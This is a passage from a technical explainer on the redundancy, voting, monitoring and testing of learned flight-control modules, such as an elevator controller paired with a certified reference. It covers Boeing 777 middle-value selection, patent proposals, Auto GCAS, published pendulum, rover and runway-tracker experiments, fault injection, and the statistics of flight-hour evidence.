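In the second row, the middle value is closer to the correct command than the reference is if either module is right. If the correct command is 3.1°, the middle value is exact and the reference is off by 1.1°. If it is 5.6°, the middle value is off by 2.5° and the reference by 3.6°. In general, the middle value is at least as close to the correct command as the reference is whenever the correct command lies between the two learned outputs or equals one of them.

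If both modules are wrong and the correct command is 1.0°, the middle value is off by 2.1° and the reference by 1.0°. Middle-value selection gives two DAL C modules a majority over the DAL A reference. The elevator arrangement avoids this by discarding both learned outputs. In the third row, middle-value selection also sends a command outside the safety domain, although a separate domain check would stop that.

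The reference also makes a poor third voter because it calculates a different kind of answer. In the first row, both learned modules are healthy and the reference is more than 1° from each of them. A rule that declared a source failed when it differed from the other two by more than 1° would disable the only certified source. Boeing's lanes avoid this problem because they all calculate the same control laws.

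The 777 also uses the middle of three readings for radio altitude, the height above the ground. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both readings. The elevator monitor likewise discards both modules' outputs when they disagree.

A third channel mainly keeps the function running. In the classic form of voting, at least two of three results must match. Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed this scheme for early computers in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. If each channel is independently wrong in one situation out of 10,000 and, as the worst case, wrong outputs always agree, the vote passes a wrong output in about three situations out of 100 million.

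| Channels | Wrong command gets through | No agreed command |
|---|---|---|
| Two, compared | p² = 1 in 100 million | 2p(1 − p), about 2 in 10,000 |
| Three, by majority | 3p² − 2p³, about 3 in 100 million | None |

A three-channel design lets a wrong command through about three times as often as a two-channel design, because any of its three pairs of channels could be wrong together. But a single error doesn't interrupt the function, as it does with two channels.

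Lyons and Vanderkulk also studied imperfect voters. In this example, a voter that fails in one situation out of a million causes about 33 times as many failures as the channels do. Designers can avoid a single voter by having every computer select the middle value, as on the 777, or by moving the selection closer to the actuators. *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions for dual dissimlar processing* (Yeh, 2007) proposes the second option, putting the selection in each actuator control unit.

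Managing redundancy in a whole vehicle is difficult, even when the rule looks simple. According to NASA's account of the Space Shuttle, the initial plan was to compare redundant data, discard any value too far from the others and take the middle one, but this process proved "extremely complex and troublesome". The Shuttle's avionics also had to manage redundancy in other systems, such as propulsion and electrical power.

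### Three proposals with one learned module

Three patent applications describe systems with one learned module, each with a different way of protecting it. A patent filing describes a proposed design but does not show how well it performs.

In EP 4209850 A1, a European patent application on real-time systems, a deterministic module decides whether to release the learned output, which resembles the active-monitor pattern of Fenn and colleagues. The module can check the sensor inputs, the learned output or both, so its condition could depend on airspeed or angle of attack. The design does not duplicate the control calculation, and the abstract gives no replacement value for a blocked output. For an elevator, designers would have to add a reference. The patent office's search report cites an earlier filing by an Airbus company as relevant, so the idea may not be entirely new.

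*Control System* (2021), a US application, calculates a conventional output and a learned output from the same inputs and blends them. An "authority parameter" sets how much each contributes. In its braking example, the conventional module orders a brake pressure of 90 bar and the learned module orders 111 bar. If the learned module has about 67% of the authority, the result is:

0.33 × 90 + 0.67 × 111 ≈ 104 bar

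The system then compares the aircraft's performance with target values, which can come from earlier operation, and raises or lowers the learned module's weight. It can also take environmental conditions into account. The aim is to transfer control in small steps while pilots gain confidence and engineers gather evidence for regulators.

Blending reduces an error in the learned output but doesn't remove it. With the same weights, a learned elevator command of 5.6° and a reference of 2.0° would give about 4.4°. If the correct command is 1.0°, the blend is still off by 3.4°. If the learned output jumps to 20°, the blend jumps to about 14°. The claims include no threshold for rejecting either output, and the weight changes only after an evaluation, which is too late for a sudden fault. Blending also loses part of the learned module's improvement when that module is right. The method is therefore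 better suited to introducing a learned controller gradually than to protecting an elevator from a dangerous command.

Romana and Howell test a learned module while it is not controlling the aircraft. A test module feeds it stored inputs and compares its outputs with stored answers. If they do not match, the test module can remove the learned module's authority before it next takes control.

Running a network on test inputs and comparing its outputs with stored answers can reveal corrupted memory or faulty hardware, but not a mistake learned in training if the stored answers come from the same network. Coverage also depends on the number of tests. A set of 300 randomly chosen tests misses corruption that changes the output for 1% of inputs about 5% of the time, and corruption that changes it for only 0.1% of inputs 74% of the time. A checksum, a number calculated from all the stored parameters,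 would detect altered memory more directly, but it would not test the processor that runs the network.

The timing of the tests suits brakes better than an elevator because a braking module is idle for most of a flight, whereas an elevator module works throughout. Engineers could test the elevator modules before departure or while the reference is in control. Testing one at any other time would suspend the consistency test.

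### A monitor that overrides the pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been used in service, but it contains no machine learning and does not duplicate any control calculation. It predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment to start a 5 g recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the pilot can override it.

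In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business gives the latest count as at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. This is the manufacturer's figure and counts only successes. Estimating the system's reliability would also require its flying hours, its unnecessary activations and the crashes it failed to prevent.

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent pilots from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024) writes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

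According to Hobbs and Li, the designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The system therefore acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up. In one study Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Auto GCAS can work without a second controller because it only has to determine where the ground is and whether the aircraft can still avoid it, which doesn't require knowing the correct stick movement. An elevator monitor can work the same way for hazards it can predict from trusted data, such as a stall, but this method can't detect a command that is merely wrong for the situation.

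### The designs side by side

The table includes a version with three learned modules, because a vote works best among channels that aim for the same answer.

| Design | Faults detected | Can it identify the faulty channel? | After the first fault | Exposure to common causes | Verification burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two learned modules and a certified reference | Outputs outside the domain; errors that differ enough | Not from a disagreement | Reference takes over | High, through shared data, requirements or sensors | High: DAL A monitor, switch and reference, plus two learned modules |
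| Airbus pairs | Divergence between command and monitoring channels | It identifies the computer but not the channel | Another pair takes over | Reduced by different computers; shared sensor data remain | High: two types of computer |
| Boeing 777 | A lane or computer that differs from the others | Yes, while three remain | Control continues with less redundancy | Reduced by different processors; shared requirements remain | High: three types of lane and two levels of comparison |
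| Three learned modules with middle-value selection | One output that differs from the other two | Usually | Control continues on the other two | High; two modules with the same error outvote the third | Very high: three learned modules and a voter |
| One learned module with a deterministic check | Outputs that violate the condition | There is only one | Output blocked | No second module to share errors; the check may share sensors | Moderate, if the condition is simple |
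| Weighted blend | Poor performance over time | No | A smaller error continues | Both outputs use the same inputs | High: every permitted mixture |
| Test against stored answers | Corruption that changes a tested output | Yes, for the tested module | Module loses its authority | Learned errors remain | Low for the test itself |
| Auto GCAS | A predicted collision with the ground | Not needed | Automatic recovery | Wrong navigation or terrain data | High, but for one hazard and one manoeuvre |

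### When another learned module is worth its cost

The fault tree's invented rates allow a rough comparison. Under these rates, each module makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, 5% of those errors have a common cause, and the domain check catches 90% of dangerous commands. With three modules, the result depends on whether a shared error affects all three or only two.

| Learned modules | Dangerous commands that pass, per hour | Justified fallbacks per hour |
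|---|---|---|
| One, with a domain check | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two, with a domain check and consistency test | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three, with a domain check and middle-value selection | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The second module cuts the rate of undetected dangerous commands by a factor of 20, but it roughly doubles the number of justified fallbacks and adds nuisance trips. A single module could match this protection if its domain check caught 99.5% of dangerous commands instead of 90%. A designer therefore first needs to know whether improving the check costs less than building, assuring and maintaining a second module. It often will if the hazard is as easy to define as a collision with the ground.

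Another option is to compare a single learned module with the reference. If the module's useful commands never differ from the reference by more than 1°, limiting the difference to 1° doesn't reduce performance, and the aircraft needs no second network. A second learned module makes more sense if good commands often differ from the reference by several degrees.

Under the ARP4754A options, the second module is useful only when the worst effect of an error inside the domain is hazardous, for which the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a domain check that catches 99% of dangerous commands, one module lets through 10⁻⁶ per hour, which exceeds the limit, while two modules let through 5 × 10⁻⁸ and meet it. The two-module figure depends on the 5% share of common errors, which would be hard to demonstrate.

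A third learned module is better when the aircraft needs to keep its learned function after a fault. In this example, it reduces justified fallbacks from about one in 5,000 hours to one in 70,000 to 220,000 hours. That could be worthwhile if the reference can fly the aircraft safely for only a short time or performs much worse. A third module is a poor way to prevent wrong commands, because three modules can let through up to three times as many as two. The monitor could instead require all three modules to agree, which would reduce wrong commands but cause more fallbacks.

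A third copy of a conventional channel is usually the better choice if the main concern is hardware faults, which are more likely to be independent than learned errors. The copy also needs no new training data. If the main concern is an error that the learned modules share, a conventionally designed third channel is more likely to help than another network trained on similar data. But that channel must perform nearly as well as the learned modules, or it will disagree with them in normal flight.

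Industry has not settled whether to vote among learned systems at all. *The Past Shapes the Future* (Traverse, 2026), a set of slides for a meeting on dependable computing, outlines possible uses of AI on the flight deck. For a virtual co-pilot that could detect an incapacitated pilot and continue to a safe landing, the slides list "DAL B?" and "Vote?".

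## Testing the arrangement

Engineers can test the arrangement in six stages, starting with the monitor's logic on an ordinary computer and ending with flights supervised by a safety pilot. Each stage costs more than the one before, and a failure in the last could kill someone. If a test fails, the engineers should therefore correct the cause and repeat every earlier stage the correction affects before continuing.

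### What experimenters have built so far

Four published projects cover different parts of the arrangement. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues used the most hardware. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026; preprint September 2025), they ran a learned controller, a monitor and a simpler backup on a rotary pendulum and on a small rover. A hypervisor, which divides one chip into isolated virtual computers, kept the learned controller apart from the monitor and the backup. Three of the authors have ties to the company behind the hypervisor.

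*Design of a Fault-Tolerant Flight Control System for a Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft* (Mortazavi and Taei, 2026) describes the only simulation that combines two learned control modules. Two networks and a classical controller each compute a command for the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. The software fault is in the classical controller and the networks compensate for it, which reverses the usual roles.

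In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu monitored a network that steers a simulated aircraft along a runway centreline. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues at Mälardalen University and the aircraft maker Saab designed monitors for a network that uses a camera to guide a landing, but they built only a small part of the system.

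| Study | Two learned modules | Domain check | Consistency test | Certified reference | Real aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesti and colleagues | No, one | Yes, on the pendulum's state and the rover's distance from obstacles | No | No, an uncertified backup | No, a real pendulum and rover |
| Mortazavi and Taei | Yes | Actuator limits only | No, a weighted vote of three commands | No | No, simulation |
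| He and colleagues | No, one | Yes, on outputs and motion | No | No, a planned fallback without switching results | No, simulation |
| Forsberg and colleagues | No, one main network | Proposed | No | No, a proposed redundant system | No, mostly theory |

The runway sign classifier has a true consistency test, but it controls nothing.

### Testing the monitor's logic

The monitor has a complete specification, so engineers can test it almost exhaustively. Each learned output can be inside the safety domain, outside it or missing. The difference between the two outputs can be within the threshold or beyond it. If five successive exceedances trigger the fallback, the counter can be anywhere from 0 to 4. That makes at most 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 cases, plus tests just above and below each limit.

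One wrong decision should block acceptance, because logic this small should make no errors. An easy mistake is to mishandle invalid results, such as zero divided by zero. Computers represent these with a value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is above or below a limit comes out false. A monitor programmed to fall back if the difference exceeds 2.5° would therefore let an invalid output through. Programming it to send the learned output only if the difference is at most 2.5° would prevent this.

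The specification can also be wrong. He et al. write their monitor's rules in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. They intend one rule to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds. As printed, the rule requires the error to stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less, within nine seconds. An error of 9° meets neither condition, so an aircraft recovering smoothly from 12° to 7° would set off the alarm on the way. Their software may not contain this mistake, but a test with a simple recovery would show whether it does.

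If a monitor checks the aircraft's state, its limits need a separate test, and a single accepted state from which the reference cannot recover would be enough to reject them. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable states by an ellipsoid. They repeatedly sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the backup failed to recover. They acknowledge that sampling cannot rule out such a state.

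### Testing each module on new data

Each module then needs a test on held-out data, meaning situations that its developers did not use for training or tuning. Acceptance should depend on the error rate in every flight condition for which the developers claim the module works, because a low average can hide a much higher error rate in one condition. For example, if an elevator module errs in one out of 100 situations near the stall and never anywhere else, and 1% of situations are near the stall, its average error rate is only one in 10,000.

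An average result can hide a lot of variation, as it does for the runway tracker. The tracker's network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller steers. At 9 am in clear weather, almost no simulated run stayed within 30 feet of the centreline and about half stayed within 40 feet. Runs that began left of the centreline tended to succeed more often than those that began right of it.

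He and colleagues then varied the time of day. With the 40-foot limit, they judged performance satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. The training images were brighter than those the network received early in the morning, and by 3 pm the aircraft's own shadow had changed the view. A test set recorded around midday would have missed both problems.

Test data can also be too easy. Mortazavi and Taei trained their networks on ten minutes of simulated flight and tested them on two minutes with different manoeuvres. Both networks followed the classical controller closely. But for slowly changing roll commands, that controller's output is a weighted sum of the roll error and the roll rate, both of which are among the networks' inputs. Reproducing this sum is weak evidence that the networks could learn a control task that has no simple formula.

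### Testing for joint errors

The joint-error test runs both modules on the same situations and counts the dangerous commands that pass both of the monitor's checks. The arrangement cannot be accepted if the upper confidence limit on the rate of these commands exceeds the rate assumed in the safety assessment. Even one such command needs an explanation before testing continues, because a shared cause could produce many more.

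Mortazavi and Taei use two different network designs, but both networks learned from the same classical controller. If that controller had made a mistake during training, both networks would have been trained to treat it as correct. The injected fault came after training and affected only the classical path, so the experiment did not test for a mistake that both networks had learned.

Their voting method also has a gap that a joint-error test would expose. It takes the median of the three commands and gives each command less weight the farther it lies from that median. It adds a penalty when two paths both stray from the median and move in a suspiciously similar way. But the median of three values is always one of the three, so if two commands nearly coincide, one of them is the median. Its distance is zero, so the penalty cannot apply to that pair.

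In the earlier elevator example, the method would receive wrong commands of 5.5° and 5.7° from the networks and a correct command of 1.0° from the classical controller. The median is 5.5°, so the correct command looks like the outlier. With the simplest weights the formula allows, and ignoring past behaviour, the vote produces a command of about 5.4°. If the monitor flags two or more paths as unhealthy, it holds the last valid command, which is a poor substitute for a certified reference in a sharp manoeuvre.

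### Injecting faults

Engineers cause rare faults deliberately because waiting for them would take too long. The aircraft in the earlier example could tolerate an elevator error of 4° for 0.25 seconds, which gives a clear limit for most of these tests.

| Where | What to inject | What blocks acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Frozen, drifting and spiking readings, alone and in pairs | An error of more than 4° for longer than 0.25 seconds |
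| Modules | Missing, stuck, scaled, jumping and slowly drifting outputs | The same |
| Timing | Late, repeated and out-of-order outputs | The monitor accepts an old output as a new one |
| Switch and reference | A stuck switch; a reference that fails while idle | One failure leaves the elevator without a safe command, or a failure stays hidden |

The timing of a sensor fault matters as much as its size. A random test could easily miss the pair of spikes that upset Qantas 72, because the second spike had to be present when the held value expired. A systematic test would vary the length of the spikes and the gap between them. Testing every combination of 50 lengths and 100 gaps would take 5,000 runs for each manoeuvre, which is practical in simulation.

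The position of a fault can also matter. He and colleagues placed a black square on the runway tracker's camera image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. The square did no harm in many places, but it could make the tracker fail near the horizon and close to the front wheel. Their monitor checks a blockage's position against a map of these sensitive regions, so it doesn't have to reject every dirty lens. They do not report how many dangerous blockages it catches or how many harmless ones trigger it.

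To imitate an attack on the rover's network, Nesti and colleagues doubled its speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, and the safe controller slowed it when it came too close to the walls. The rover finished the course of about 20 metres without an emergency stop. The speed limits worked when a command was too large, but a steering command in the wrong direction would have been a harder test.

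In the aileron simulation, the fault began after 25 seconds, weakening the classical controller's command by 30% and adding a constant offset of about 2.9°, a slow drift and some noise. The voting system shifted most of the weight to the two networks, and the aircraft kept following its roll command, even in severe simulated gusts. Mortazavi and Taei present these results mainly as graphs, without a table of errors or a count of repeated trials. They tested one fault at one moment, so the results do not show how the system would respond if the fault began halfway through a roll.

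The pendulum's control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the monitor's domain to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest finished with only 0.02 milliseconds to spare. None was late, but if the measurements were independent, the true share of late outputs could still be as high as three in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At 250 cycles per second, that would be one late output about every 13 seconds on average.

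The design can handle a late output, because the monitor checks whether the network's message is fresh. The elevator monitor needs the same check, and engineers should test it by delaying messages. None of the four projects reports a test in which the switch itself failed.

### Closing the loop

Engineers connect the modules, the monitor and the reference to a model of the aircraft and run them together, because in flight a module's mistake affects its next input. A wrong elevator command, for example, changes the aircraft's attitude, which the module must then respond to. Small errors that look harmless one at a time can build up into an oscillation. Tests on recorded data miss this because the module's commands do not change the recorded inputs.

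The arrangement should not be accepted at this stage if a load exceeds the structural limit, the fallback comes after the aircraft has left the recoverable set, or there are more nuisance trips than the safety assessment allows. Repeated switching between the modules and the reference is also a warning sign, even if the aircraft stays within its limits.

In the pendulum experiment, a network trained in simulated episodes of at most four seconds and then balanced a physical pendulum. The monitor calculates an instability index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. It switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index falls to 0.1. In the published example, someone pushed the pendulum and the network destabilized it further. The backup restored the balance, and the network took over again.

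That is one recorded recovery, and Nesti and colleagues do not say how many pushes they tried. A strict proof of safety also requires predicting the next state, but they left this step out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They say the omission never caused a failure in their experiments.

The rover's monitor has three zones around obstacles. It caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the first and 1 metre per second in the second, and stops the rover in the third. The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at about 3 metres per second to check that it stopped in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle.

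In ordinary runs, the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second, so only the deliberate tests exercised the two speed caps. Similarly, thousands of simulated flights would provide almost no evidence about an elevator monitor's fallback if none of them triggered it.

### Flying with a safety pilot

Flight tests should begin with the certified reference flying the aircraft and the modules in shadow mode. The modules can then take over in steady flight at a safe height, and later in sharper manoeuvres. Because a safety pilot would be too slow to correct an elevator fault, the automatic fallback must pass its tests before the modules control the elevator.

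The flights should stop if the pilot has to step in because the monitor did not, if engineers cannot reproduce a fallback from the recordings, or if the modules disagree more than the simulation predicted. In the earlier example, the difference between healthy outputs had a standard deviation of 0.42°. If flight recordings showed 0.6° instead, the difference would exceed a 2.5° threshold more than five times an hour rather than 0.0007 times, which a few hours in shadow mode could reveal.

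A search for flight tests from 2025 and 2026 found no published figures on how often a monitor replaced a learned controller's commands, even for the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force has flown learned controllers with safety pilots on board. A useful report would give the number of fallbacks, the cause of each, the flying time and any dangerous commands the monitor missed, because ten hours without a fallback could mean either that the controller was excellent or that the monitor's limits were too wide.

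Neither NASA's modified F-15 nor the German drone described earlier had two learned control modules.

### Why flying hours are not enough

Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures satisfies:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n hours of testing, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The last column assumes a test fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

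| Target per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

If one failure occurs in testing, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so meeting the 10⁻⁹ target would take about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers retrain a module, the old hours no longer count in full, because the new parameters may produce new errors.

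A more typical test programme of 100 hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100 hours. Such a programme is too short even to confirm that nuisance trips stay within the permitted rate of one in 1,000 hours.

A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, could complete 3 billion hours in 125 days, but the 3/n limit would then apply only to the simulated aircraft. If the simulator leaves out a kind of ice or a sensor fault, running it for more hours will not test how the arrangement responds to that condition.

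### Arguing from separately tested parts

Because nobody can test the whole system for long enough, engineers have to multiply results from its parts. In the fault tree, the rate of undetected shared errors was a module's error rate, times the share of its errors common to both modules, times the share of those that the improved domain check missed:

10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Each factor looks testable. The first can be supported by 30,000 test hours in which nothing goes wrong. For the second, engineers need 60 errors by one module, none of them shared by the other. For the third, they need 300 shared errors, all of which the domain check catches.

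But at the assumed rates, one module would take about 600,000 hours of ordinary flight to make 60 errors, and the two modules would take 60 million hours to make 300 shared errors. The engineers would have to produce most of these errors through injected faults and unusually difficult simulations. The argument then depends on whether these artificial errors resemble the ones the modules would make in service.

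If engineers inject random elevator commands between −20° and +20°, a safety domain from −4° to +6° rejects 75% of them. But if nine out of ten real errors fall inside the domain, the same check catches only 10% of them. Engineers should therefore test with the modules' actual errors from difficult simulations wherever they can, and use invented errors mainly to look for weaknesses.

The argument must also allow for conditions that make several parts worse at once. Suppose gusts occupy 1% of flying time. In gusts, a module errs once in 100 hours and the monitor misses half of its errors, while neither fails at any other time. Averaged over all flying time, the module errs once in 10,000 hours and the monitor's miss rate is 0.5%. Multiplying these averages gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ undetected errors per hour, but the true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher. The calculation therefore needs separate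 error and miss rates for each flight condition.

Testing the parts separately also misses faults in how they connect and in the hardware they share. If a module sends angles in radians and a monitor reads them as degrees, each can still pass all its own tests. In the pendulum and rover experiments, the hypervisor protects the backup from software faults in the network's domain, but both domains run on one chip, so a chip failure could stop both. Engineers need to test the assembled system with its real sensors, power supplies and clocks, and show by analysis that no single failure defeats it.

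The uncertainties in the three factors also add up. If each factor has an upper limit with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three limits hold can be as low as 85%. The engineers must test each factor to a higher confidence or accept a weaker conclusion about their product.

Each additional monitor adds a factor and a set of connections to test. In their landing system design, Forsberg and colleagues placed five monitoring functions around one main network, and two of the five rely on neural networks themselves. They concluded in 2020 that a real safety-critical implementation would be "extremely difficult" because of both the network's intended task and the monitors needed to make it fail safely. They recommended such networks only for the most valuable uses.

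That judgement concerns images and comes from a largely theoretical design, not from failed tests. A 512 by 512 image contains 262,144 pixels, each with about 16.8 million possible colours, while an elevator module may need only a handful of measurements. The elevator's inputs are therefore much easier to cover, and its monitor is easier to specify. But having fewer inputs does not make shared errors more frequent in testing, so the factor that matters most in the fault tree would still have the least direct evidence.
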